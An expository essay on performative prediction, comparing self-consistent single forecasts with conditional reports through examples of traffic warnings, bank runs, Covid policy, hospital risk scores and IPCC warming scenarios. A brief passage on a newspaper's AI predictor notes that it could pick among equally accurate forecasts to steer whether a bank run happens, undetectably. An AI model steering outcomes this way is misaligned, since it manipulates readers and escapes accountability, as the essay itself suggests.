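# Reporting how an outcome depends on the forecast instead of a single forecast

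## When announcing a forecast changes the outcome

Some forecasts change the outcome they describe. When a traffic service warns of a jam, drivers take another road. When a newspaper reports that a bank may fail, depositors withdraw their money, and the bank becomes more likely to fail. The forecaster cannot first work out what will happen and then publish it, because what will happen depends partly on what she publishes. One proposed remedy is to replace the single number with a report of what would happen after each possible announcement, or after each way people might respond.

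A forecast can change the outcome it predicts only if people read it and act on it. Merton (1948) observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit, whereas a rumour of insolvency can ruin a solvent bank. His example, the Last National Bank, was fictitious, as the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes, but he meant it to represent hundreds of real banks in the 1930s.

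Economists had worried about the problem for longer. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 thesis that any economic forecast with enough authority would set off activity that invalidated it. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins with his argument. Two papers in 1954 answered that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, was about prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon was about election forecasts.

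Machine learning researchers took up the subject much later. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of predictive models that change the data they must fit, and called such predictions performative. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the word comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" is performing an apology rather than describing one.

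### No correct number: the traffic forecast

The *announcement* is whatever the predictor makes public. It may be a number, a table, or a refusal to answer, since people draw conclusions from silence too. The *response map* is the function f that gives the outcome that would follow each possible announcement, or the probability of that outcome. A forecast p is *self-consistent* if it is still correct once people have read it and reacted, so that f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f.

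Now take a traffic service that announces, each afternoon, the probability p of a jam on the main road that evening. If p is at most 0.5, drivers stay on the main road and the chance of a jam is 0.8. If p is above 0.5, they divert and the chance is 0.2. The response map has just two values:

f(p) = 0.8 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = 0.2 if p > 0.5.

No probability the service announces can be correct. Announcing 0.5 or less produces a chance of 0.8, and announcing more than 0.5 produces a chance of 0.2. In both cases, the resulting chance lies outside the range of announcements that produces it. The smallest error comes from announcing 0.5, which understates the risk by 0.3. Revising the forecast does not help, because if the service announces 0.8, the drivers divert, and when it lowers its figure to 0.2 in response, they come back and the chance returns to 0.8.

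This is the nonexistence problem. It arises even though the service knows f exactly, so more data would not help. Merton called a forecast that destroys itself in this way a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote and set the type aside. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a Covid-19 example with the same structure. Policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing then prevents the infections.

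The result in the traffic example depends on the jump at 0.5. If drivers had different thresholds, more of them would leave the main road as p rose, and the chance of a jam would fall gradually and at some point equal the announced figure. This gradual response is probably more realistic for a large crowd, but less so where one body decides, since a government either imposes a restriction or does not. Economic theory also suggests that the problem is not limited to this example. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of general exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

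### Too many correct numbers: the bank run

The opposite trouble can arise when people do what they expect others to do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the probability p before they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the response map is

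f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at p = 0.1, p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, so f(p) = p at all three, and a newspaper that publishes 10%, 60% or 90% is right. Between these values, the chance of a run differs from the announced figure. It is about 0.25 after an announcement of 0.3, and about 0.77 after 0.75. The forecast of 0.6 is correct but unstable. If the newspaper kept replacing its figure with the probability that the last figure had produced, the figure would drift towards 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6 and towards 0.9 from any starting point above it.

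Accuracy cannot settle which of the three forecasts to publish. All are honest, but a run is nine times as likely after one as after another. Whoever picks the forecast therefore partly determines what happens to the bank, and nobody could detect the choice by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Merton complained of something close to this selection problem when he wrote that the prophet of a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the course of events as proof that he was right all along. Oesterheld and colleagues would prefer a powerful predictor to ignore its influence on the world or, failing that, to choose good fixed points over bad ones, but requiring honesty alone ensures neither.

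Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, compares traffic jams with bank runs. He calls drivers "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and depositors "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. The direction of the reaction largely determines which of the two problems can arise. If f never rises as p rises, at most one forecast satisfies f(p) = p, so there is nothing to select, but there may be no such forecast if f jumps. If f never falls as p rises, at least one forecast satisfies f(p) = p even if f jumps, and there may be many.

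### Three kinds of conditional report

A forecaster who has no number to give, or too many, can still publish a list of ifs. The condition after the "if" may be an announcement, a response or an outside event, and the resulting reports are easy to confuse. For the traffic service, the response map and the *response-conditional forecast*, a list with one forecast for each response people might make, look like this:

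| Report | Condition | Chance of a jam |
|---|---|---|
| Response map | The service announces p ≤ 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Response map | The service announces p > 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Response-conditional forecast | Drivers stay on the main road | 0.8 |
| Response-conditional forecast | Drivers divert | 0.2 |

The response map and the response-conditional forecast give the same figures but require different knowledge. To write down the response map, the service must know the drivers' threshold. It doesn't need the threshold for the response-conditional forecast, which starts with what the drivers do. Let g be the rule that leads from announcements to responses and h the rule that leads from responses to outcomes. Then the response map is f(p) = h(g(p)), and the response-conditional forecast is h.

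g is often the hard part to estimate. Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know, among many other things, how far suppliers will believe her, so she may never find the correct public prediction even where one exists. A service that publishes only h avoids this problem, but it also tells readers less. A driver who reads "0.8 if drivers stay, 0.2 if they divert" has not learned whether to expect a jam tonight. The example also doesn't specify what drivers would do after reading such a pair, because their rule applies to a single number.

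Boeken and colleagues do settle this for their Covid case. Policy makers read a forecast of infections for each of two actions and choose the action with the lower forecast. Both forecasts remain correct because they affect infections only through the choice of policy, a property the paper calls forecast-invariance.

The list of responses has to include the ones that matter. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants whom its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. A separate prediction for each interest rate might solve this problem. But customers may also change their payment patterns to get a better rating from the model, and a list of interest rates doesn't include this response.

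Scenarios that depend on outside events are different from those that depend on the forecast itself. The traffic service might publish one figure for snowy evenings and another for dry ones, but neither the service nor the drivers control whether it snows. Central banks publish scenarios of this kind. Alongside its March baseline projections, the ECB (2026), the central bank of the euro area, published scenarios for the size and persistence of an energy price shock, and its staff did not assign them probabilities. Three months later, with the Strait of Hormuz closed and oil even more expensive, the ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) again included a severe scenario and alternative energy price paths.

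In such a scenario, the forecast can still affect the outcome. Drivers read the forecast on a snowy evening and decide whether to stay or divert, so the figure for snowy evenings may still have no correct value. In the March scenarios, the ECB staff assumed no monetary or fiscal reaction beyond the baseline, so the energy price changed between scenarios but the policy response did not. However, not everything called a scenario is of this kind. Climate scientists also use the word for projections of temperature under different amounts of air pollution, which governments can reduce after reading the projections, so Boeken and colleagues count these as conditional forecasts. The distinction depends on whether the readers, or someone who listens to them, can bring the condition about.

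### Interventions, and models in place of numbers

An entry in a response map describes what would happen if the service made a certain announcement, which can differ from what has usually happened after that announcement. If the service tends to announce high figures on concert nights, for example, the frequency of jams after high announcements reflects both the effect of the announcement and the effect of the concert. An *intervention*, written do(·), sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes, which is different from merely observing its value. The chance of a jam given do(p) is the chance if the service announces p regardless of what is on that night. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast F of an outcome Y correct when F = P(Y | do(F)), which is the condition f(p) = p written in causal notation.

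In machine learning, a whole model usually causes the change, rather than one published figure. A bank's credit model, for instance, gives each applicant a separate prediction. The *distribution map* D takes a model with parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that arises once somebody deploys that model. Perdomo and colleagues describe D(θ) as the result of an intervention that sets the parameters to θ. They also assume that the same model produces the same distribution whenever someone deploys it, regardless of earlier deployments.

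A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss, or average penalty for error, when each candidate is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. The two models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with the example of a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the true probability. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

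When μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is +1, the stable model predicts 0.75, which is the true chance. The optimal model predicts about 0.83, and the true chance is then about 0.77. Its loss is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated prediction pushes the coin towards a more predictable bias. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning".

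The traffic service has no stable number to announce, because a single number is stable exactly when it is self-consistent, and no number is self-consistent here. Under squared error, the optimal number is 0.5, but the service that announces it is off by 0.3 every evening. A forecaster has more options if it can choose its forecast at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies random mixtures of models and, for convex losses, gives a method for finding an approximately stable mixture under any distribution map, even one with jumps.

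Stability is much easier to verify than optimality. One deploys the model, collects the resulting data, and checks whether another model fits them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model, even if a better one exists. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that verifying optimality requires comparing the model with every alternative on the data that alternative would have produced, and most of the alternatives were never deployed.

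## The case for one self-consistent number

A forecaster who can find a number that stays correct after she announces it seems not to need a map. The number already allows for the public's reaction, so readers can use it without knowing how other readers will behave. They can also compare it with what happens, whereas most entries of a map describe what would have followed announcements that nobody made. The two 1954 papers proved that such a number exists whenever the response map is continuous. Recent work in machine learning does not assume that the map is continuous or that the forecaster knows it at the start, but the resulting forecasts are correct only in a weaker sense.

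### Crossing the diagonal

The belief that correct public forecasts are impossible came from an infinite regress. The forecaster predicts, people react, she adjusts for their reaction, they react to the adjusted forecast, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, showed that she can avoid the regress by solving an equation.

If the forecast is a probability and f is continuous on the closed interval from 0 to 1, then f(p) = p for at least one p. The gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no probability is above 1. Since the gap is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in the interval. On a graph, this is where the curve of f meets the diagonal.

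Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to extend this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once. Allen and Jordan (1998), in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, describe the kind of reaction Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind. If producers expect a large price increase, they invest and produce more, and the price rises by less than they expected. If the reaction is continuous, some smaller forecast will be exactly right. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, where the forecaster keeps the prediction to herself.

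The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a series of falsified forecasts, each adjusted for the reaction to the one before, would eventually reach a correct one. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake. A smoothed version of the traffic example shows why. Let the chance of a jam be 0.8 for announcements up to 0.4, 0.2 for announcements from 0.6 upwards, and 2 − 3p for an announcement p in between. Solving 2 − 3p = p gives a correct forecast of 0.5. But a service that starts at 0.45 and replaces each forecast with the chance of a jam it produced will publish 0.65, then 0.2, and then alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 without ever reaching 0.5.

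If the service knows f, it can find 0.5 quickly by checking the sign of the gap at the midpoint of the interval, keeping the half where the sign changes, and repeating. No method this simple works for a model with many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) examines how hard it is to compute a stable model when one exists. In the simplest cases, the difficulty depends on how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. If the data move less than one unit, repeated retraining converges. If they move slightly more than one unit, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in a general game, and computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists. A proof that the right forecast exists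 may therefore be of little help in computing it.

### Where the proof fails

In the original traffic example, the proof works at the end points, because the gap is +0.8 at p = 0 and −0.8 at p = 1. It fails at the next step because the gap jumps from +0.3 at p = 0.5 to about −0.3 just above it, so it changes sign without ever being zero.

Simon's voters come in whole numbers, so their vote share moves in steps, but these are too small to matter in a large electorate with varied opinions. Jumps are harder to dismiss when an institution acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that public schools often assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. Two students with almost the same forecast may then get different treatment.

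To use the proof, the forecaster must also know f, including how far people will believe her. Palacio-Vera shows that she can sometimes do without this last piece of knowledge. In his model, people revise their expectations after each error, and if enough of them are "hermits", as drivers are, their behaviour settles at an equilibrium that does not depend on the forecast. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe her. Among "trackers", such as depositors, credibility matters a great deal. A forecaster whom everyone believes can be right in public even where no correct private forecast is possible.

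### How narrow the data must be

As Allen and Jordan note, Grunberg and Modigliani did not model how prices form, so they assumed that f was continuous instead of deriving this from the behaviour of buyers and sellers. In the explicit model of exchange that Jordan used in 1980, the guarantee fails unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data.

The forecaster's choice of data matters because a forecast can reveal the data behind it. Suppose an economy can be in one of two states, which only some traders can tell apart. If the forecaster announces a different price for each state, the other traders can infer the state from her figure. Suppose that, once they know it, their trades make the price the same in both states. Then she should have announced the same figure for both. But if she does, the uninformed traders learn nothing, the prices differ, and she is wrong again. Making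 the two figures very close doesn't help, because any difference reveals the state. The resulting prices jump when the difference reaches zero, even if every trader responds smoothly to prices, so the crossing argument does not apply.

Jordan (1982), in *Admissible market data structures*, gives an idea of how strict such conditions are, though the paper is about the data traders use rather than public forecasts as such. Jordan examines which market data traders can observe if an equilibrium with correct expectations is to exist in general. If a trader bases his expectations on any market data that vary, he must observe at least the equilibrium price and his own equilibrium trade, so trading volume alone would not qualify.

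Later results were more favourable. Allen and Jordan give a simple example of an economy with no such equilibrium, but they also report that equilibria that reveal all the traders' information exist, except in rare cases, in smooth economies that meet certain conditions on the number of dimensions. Jordan's result therefore leaves room for correct public forecasts, but it removes the general guarantee for a forecaster who uses whatever data she can get, as most forecasters do.

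### Correct on average, without continuity

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, changes what the forecaster has to achieve. He lets her choose her announcement at random and asks whether her forecasts pass a set of statistical tests. Let x be what she knows beforehand, such as the day of the week, p the probability she announces, and y the outcome, equal to 1 if there is a jam and 0 if not. Her forecasts pass if

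|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen collection C,

where E is the average over cases and ε is a small tolerance. Each test c gives weights to the cases. If c is always 1, the condition requires the average announcement to match the frequency of jams, which is the guarantee that Perdomo attributes to the 1954 papers. If c is 1 on Fridays and 0 on other days, the two must match on Fridays as well. Other tests give more weight to high forecasts, to check whether she exaggerates.

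The outcome may depend on the forecast in any way, with or without jumps, and the forecaster need not know how. Perdomo assumes only that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that forecasts do not alter x. He uses algorithms from a seemingly harder problem, online calibration, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome and may try to make the forecast wrong. Statisticians have known for decades how to keep the forecaster's accumulated error small relative to the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. The same algorithms work for the drivers in the traffic example, who are a much milder opponent because they follow a fixed rule.

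In one of these algorithms, K29, the forecaster adds up her past errors (outcome minus announcement) for each candidate p, giving more weight to cases in which the announcement was close to p and the circumstances were similar to the current ones. If the total at p = 1 is zero or more, she announces 1. If the total at p = 0 is zero or less, she announces 0. Otherwise the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and she announces a p at which it is zero. Such a p exists because she chose weights that vary continuously with p. This is the crossing argument of 1954 applied to a function that she builds from her own records, so it works even if the drivers' behavior doesn't vary smoothly with the forecast.

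After n rounds she has n forecasting rules. For each new case she picks one of them at random and announces the figure it gives. Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, her error on every test is at most

R(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where R(n) is the limit on her accumulated error in the game and |C| is the number of tests. Since the best-known algorithms keep R(n) to the order of √n, the whole bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many observations. No method can improve on this rate in general, because it already applies to estimating the bias of an ordinary coin.

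The rate is good, but the bound can still be large. For K29 with a finite set of tests, R(n) is at most √(n|C|). With ten tests, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 observations, the bound is about 0.12. A credit model could collect that many observations quickly, but a service that makes one forecast a day would need 27 years. The actual error may be much smaller, because the bound must hold for every possible public.

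Farina and Perdomo extend the approach to models that change x as well as y. They use no-regret algorithms, whose long-run average loss is no worse than the best fixed model's in hindsight. A random choice among the models that such an algorithm produces is approximately stable, whatever the distribution map. This also holds when several navigation apps forecast the same roads, as long as each uses a no-regret algorithm.

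### Why no single announcement need be correct

Suppose the traffic service tosses a fair coin each afternoon and announces either 0.50 or 0.51. Drivers stay on the main road when they hear 0.50 and divert when they hear 0.51. Over many evenings, there is a jam half the time and the average announcement is 0.505. The service can make this gap of 0.005 as small as it likes by moving the two figures closer together.

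Yet every one of its announcements is badly wrong, since the chance of a jam is 0.8 after an announcement of 0.50 and 0.2 after an announcement of 0.51. The errors cancel only because a test that varies continuously with p gives 0.50 and 0.51 almost the same weight. Anyone who looked separately at the evenings after "0.50" would soon notice that most of them had jams. This is why Perdomo's guarantee for K29 covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast. No randomisation could pass a test that checks each forecast separately here, because f(p) differs from p at every p.

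The result also depends on Farina and Perdomo's assumption that students respond to the particular prediction made about them, not to the mixture of models behind it. If the traffic service told drivers about the coin, they would be responding to a different announcement, and the response map for single figures doesn't specify what they would do.

The 1954 theorem guarantees a number that is correct for a single event, whereas Perdomo's guarantees a forecasting method that is correct on average. Being correct on average may be enough for a lender with thousands of applicants, but it is much less useful to the depositors of one bank, who want to know about one possible run.

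### Calibrated and useless

Perdomo's second theorem shows that forecasts can pass the tests and still be worthless. He constructs a response map in which the announcement has a strong effect, but the outcome never quite agrees with it:

f(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

Again, no number is self-consistent. A forecaster who mixes equally between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it passes every bounded test that is continuous in the forecast, to any desired tolerance. Her squared error is about 0.25, which is also the variance of the outcome, so her forecasts explain none of that variance. If she had always announced 0, the event would have happened 1% of the time and her squared error would have been 0.01, the same error as if she had always announced 1. No fixed announcement does noticeably worse than her mixture. But getting the lower error would mean steering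 the event, which a forecaster may have no right to do.

In the traffic example, the same mixture is about the best the service can do. Its squared error is again about 0.25, but no fixed announcement has an error below 0.25. Announcing 0 or 1 gives an error of 0.8. So a calibrated forecast near 0.5 has almost the lowest possible error under one response map and almost the highest under another. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions on the map would ensure that stable forecasts are also optimal.

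A reader who sees only "0.5" cannot tell whether a different announcement would have made the event almost impossible or merely made the forecast worse. Similarly, when the newspaper correctly forecasts a 10% chance of a bank run, its readers cannot tell that 60% and 90% would also have been correct had it published them. The 10% may be enough for a depositor deciding what to do today, but a bank supervisor would also want to know that one alarming headline could make a run likely.

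## The case for publishing what follows from each response

A bank supervisor cannot learn from a single figure, even a self-consistent one, what an alarming headline would do. The forecaster could instead leave the public's reaction out of the forecast and publish what would follow from each possible reaction. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, argues that a prediction affects the outcome through the action people take in response, so "conditioning on it removes the performative aspect". Hudson adds that a predictor may then misreport to influence which action people take, but this incentive problem doesn't affect whether a correct report exists. Boeken and colleagues turn Hudson's remark about conditioning into a theorem, which also shows how much the remark assumes.

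### The Covid forecast as a pair

In Boeken and colleagues' simplified Covid example, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the announced probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always occur, so no single forecast is correct.

Suppose the forecaster instead publishes two probabilities of many infections, 1 without distancing and 0 with it. If policy makers compare them and choose distancing, infections stay low and the figure for distancing is right. If a court strikes the measure down, many people fall ill and the figure for no distancing is right. Both figures are correct whatever policy makers do, because neither depends on their decision. Policy makers may still switch abruptly between policies, but the switch that made the single forecast fail now affects only which figure applies.

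### When the response is enough

The pair stays correct because the example has the property of forecast-invariance. If F is the forecast, A the response and Y the outcome, this means that

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

The condition is that, given the response, the chance of the outcome doesn't depend on what the forecaster announced. If this holds, P(Y | A) is the only correct list. This solves both of the original problems, because the forecaster always has a correct list to publish and never has to choose between several.

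How could she know that the condition holds? She might draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The Covid example has the graph

forecast → response → outcome.

A test called *d-separation* shows whether fixing the response cuts every connection between forecast and outcome. One traces each path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Fixing a variable blocks a path if the variable is a link in a chain, as the response is here, or a common cause of its two neighbours on the path. But a *collider*, a variable into which both neighbouring arrows point, blocks the path unless one fixes it or something it affects.

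An example shows why the reversal happens. Suppose a government imposes distancing either because the forecast is alarming or because hospitals have told it about a dangerous new variant. Distancing is then stronger evidence of the variant when it follows a mild forecast than when it follows an alarming one. So among weeks with distancing, the forecast is correlated with the variant, and therefore with infections, even though it has no effect on the variant.

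| Causal graph | Does fixing the response separate forecast from outcome? |
|---|---|
| forecast → response → outcome | Yes, because the only path runs through the response |
| The same, plus forecast → fear → outcome | No, because the path through fear stays open |
| The same, plus response ← hidden cause → outcome | No, because fixing the response opens a path through the hidden cause |

Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues concerns a forecaster who knows the graph but not the size or shape of the effects. A correct conditional forecast exists in every model compatible with the graph if and only if the response d-separates the forecast from the outcome. Forecast-invariance holds in every such model under exactly the same condition. d-separation implies forecast-invariance by a standard rule of causal calculus, and the forecaster can then publish P(Y | A).

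The 1954 theorem requires a response map without jumps, and to use it the forecaster generally has to know how the public will react. Theorem 1 allows any jumps in people's behaviour and doesn't require the forecaster to know how they will behave. But she must know every route by which her announcement can affect the outcome, which may be just as hard. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be difficult to justify in practice.

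### What the reader gains

When no single number is self-consistent, listing the outcome that follows from each response gives the reader figures that remain true after publication. Such a list can be better even when a self-consistent number exists.

Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), discuss an algorithm that predicts the risk of death for pneumonia patients arriving at a hospital. In the historical data, patients with asthma have a low risk because doctors used to send them straight to intensive care. A doctor who sees "low risk" may well send such a patient home. The prediction is right for patients who get the usual treatment, but the doctor assumes it holds whatever she does. "High risk" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the patient will probably die unless the doctor intervenes, or that he will probably die even if she does.

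Patients can still die unnecessarily even if the algorithm is repaired to give a risk figure that stays correct after doctors act on it. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die if admitted and 30% if sent home, and doctors who read a risk of p admit a share 4p of them, up to everyone at p = 0.25. The self-consistent forecast is 15%, because it leads doctors to admit 60% of the patients, and 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15% of them die. The forecast is correct, but the 40% sent home face six times the risk they would face if admitted. Zezulka and Genin make this objection in general terms, arguing that a middling forecast that comes true has failed at its purpose. If the doctors had instead read "5% if admitted, 30% if sent home", they could have admitted everyone, given enough beds, and 5% would have died.

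The gain is smaller when there are several self-consistent forecasts, as in the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues. The outcome there is the depositors' response itself, so a forecast conditional on that response would read "if depositors run, there will be a run". To publish useful conditional forecasts, the newspaper has to forecast a later event, such as the bank's failure. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.9 after a run and 0.02 otherwise. These figures are the same whether depositors would have made a run forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% come true, so the newspaper no longer has to choose among the three. A central bank deciding whether to stop a run could use the figures, but they are less useful to a depositor, who mainly wants to know whether the other depositors will run. Election forecasts have the same limitation, since the voters' response to the forecast is the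 election result.

### Entries that nobody can check

Only one response usually happens, so only one entry in the list can be checked against what happened. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of correctness. A list is *observationally correct* if it is right for every response that could occur after the list is published, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the responses that have no chance of occurring. The right figure for a response that has no chance of occurring is the probability of the outcome if someone imposed that response from outside.

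The traffic service can have a flawless record even if a false figure leads drivers to the worse option. Suppose it correctly publishes a 0.8 probability of a jam if drivers stay on the main road, but publishes 0.9 instead of 0.2 if they divert. Drivers choose the option with the lower figure, so they stay, and there is a jam on 80% of evenings, as forecast. The 0.9 is an *unobserved branch*, an entry for a response that did not occur. It remains unobserved because it is false, since drivers would have diverted if the service had published 0.2, and would have found that figure to be correct.

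So publishing a list does not protect readers from a forecast that shapes its own evidence. The 0.9 was never true, while a self-fulfilling number at least becomes true once people act on it. Requiring only observational correctness would not make a correct list easier to guarantee either, because the condition on the graph in Theorem 1 is the same for both standards.

### Routes missing from the list

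Suppose a health agency estimates the probability of many infections at 0.8 without a distancing order and 0.2 with one, assuming that residents otherwise behave as usual. It publishes both figures for the government, but residents read them too. If the published figure for "no order" is above 0.5, residents get scared and stay home voluntarily, which lowers the probability of many infections without an order to 0.3. With an order, they stay home anyway, so the probability remains 0.2.

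The published 0.8 is now false. Replacing it with 0.3 does not help, because that would reassure residents, who would go out and bring the chance back to 0.8. Any figure up to 0.5 produces 0.8 and any higher figure produces 0.3, so this entry has no correct value. It has the same problem as the original single forecast. If the government reads "0.8 or 0.2" and issues the order, nobody will find out that the 0.8 was false. The order will seem to have cut the risk by 60 percentage points, when it actually cut it by 10.

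The other half of the proof of Theorem 1 uses a more extreme version of this example. If the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the listed responses, Boeken and colleagues can construct a world in which every possible list contains an error. Suppose, for example, that every response occurs some of the time, and that the outcome has probability 0.3 if 0.8 appears anywhere in the list and 0.8 if it doesn't. If a list contains 0.8, the true probability is 0.3, so every entry of 0.8 is wrong. If it doesn't, the true probability is 0.8, so every entry is wrong.

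Such a world is possible, but the forecaster may not live in it. Without separation she loses the guarantee, though she may still have a correct list. Suppose that fear grows gradually, so that the chance of many infections without an order is 0.8 − 0.6q when the agency publishes q. Then q = 0.5 is correct, but to find it the agency must know how frightened people become at each figure, and must again solve for a fixed point. Two unlisted routes might also cancel exactly, but it would be rash to count on that.

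The agency can fix this by adding the missing route to its list. With separate entries for residents who go out and residents who stay at home, it can publish 0.8 and 0.3 for the case without an order, and neither figure depends on what it announces. Boeken and colleagues allow for this by letting A stand for several variables. But the list grows quickly, since ten responses that may or may not happen have 1,024 combinations. The agency can also list only the routes it has thought of. For example, it might forecast a fuel shortage with and without a release of government reserves, but overlook that traders may buy ahead and raise the price before the government decides.

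Zezulka and Genin consider two such routes in the hospital. Doctors who read that a patient will do well if admitted may become complacent and treat him less carefully, or the patient may overhear the forecast and be so alarmed that treatment works less well. Zezulka and Genin think it is usually realistic to ignore both effects if the people who decide on treatment are not those who give it, and if the forecast is either kept private to the decision-makers or passed on tactfully. These conditions are sensible for a hospital file, but a traffic warning or an epidemic forecast in the newspapers is not private, and nobody can pass it on tactfully to a whole population. The assumption therefore needs a separate defence for each public forecast.

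### A hidden common cause

A list can also be wrong even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. In the main version of their theory, Boeken and colleagues assume that no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. The new variant example shows why they need this assumption.

Let the variant be present half the time. The government knows when it is, and the health agency does not. The chances of many infections are:

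| | Without distancing | With distancing |
|---|---|---|
| Variant present | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Variant absent | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The government always imposes distancing if the published list shows that it lowers the risk by at least 0.3. Otherwise it does so only when the variant is present.

Suppose the agency publishes the averages, 0.7 without distancing and 0.25 with it. The reduction is 0.45, so the government always imposes distancing, and many infections follow in 25% of cases. Suppose instead that it publishes 0.5 and 0.4. The reduction is 0.1, so the government imposes distancing only against the variant, and many infections follow in 40% of the cases with distancing and 50% of those without. Whichever list the agency publishes, it will match everything anyone observes.

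The agency therefore still has to choose between forecasts, a problem the list was supposed to remove, and its record cannot settle the choice. Distancing lowers the risk by 0.5 when the variant is present and by 0.4 when it is absent, so a list that shows a reduction of 0.1 badly misleads a government deciding whether to impose it. Only the list with 0.7 and 0.25 gives the chances if someone imposed or withheld distancing from outside, regardless of whether the variant was present. If the agency learned about the variant, it could publish a separate pair for each case. Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to forecasts that depend on background information in this way, provided that the response and the background information together separate the forecast from the outcome.

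### Warming under each emissions path

The most familiar lists of this kind come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's *Glossary* distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions, for instance about economic and technological development, that "may or may not be realized". In its 2021 summary for policymakers, the IPCC gave these best estimates of warming since 1850–1900, with the very likely range for the end of the century in the last column:

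| Greenhouse gas emissions | 2021–2040 | 2081–2100 | Range, 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.5°C | 1.4°C | 1.0 to 1.8°C |
| Low | 1.5°C | 1.8°C | 1.3 to 2.4°C |
| Intermediate | 1.5°C | 2.7°C | 2.1 to 3.5°C |
| High | 1.5°C | 3.6°C | 2.8 to 4.6°C |
| Very high | 1.6°C | 4.4°C | 3.3 to 5.7°C |

The five estimates for the period up to 2040 are almost the same, so a single figure would be safe to announce, whatever governments did after reading it. Boeken and colleagues note that one group of forecasters in Germany and Poland took a similar approach during the pandemic, predicting infections only over periods too short for new health measures to make much difference. By the end of the century, however, the best estimates differ by three degrees, and a single figure would amount to a forecast of climate policy.

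Forecast-invariance is unusually plausible here because a published projection can change the temperature only by changing what people do. Each scenario also covers several routes for that influence, since it specifies land use and air pollution as well as greenhouse gases. But if the projections alarmed governments into spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, the temperature would no longer match the one projected for the emissions that actually occurred. The list of five scenarios is also incomplete, as the IPCC acknowledges, because the world may follow a path between or outside them.

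*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) describes the seven newer scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC assessment. Using a simple climate model, Hausfather estimates that they lead to between 1.6°C and 3.3°C of warming in 2100. The designers dropped emissions as high as those in the old top scenario as implausible, partly because renewable energy became cheap and partly because governments adopted climate policies. If the IPCC had announced 4.4°C as its single forecast, and the announcement had helped bring about those policies, the forecast would now look like a blunder. As one entry in a list, the 4.4°C figure still describes roughly what would happen if emissions rose that far.

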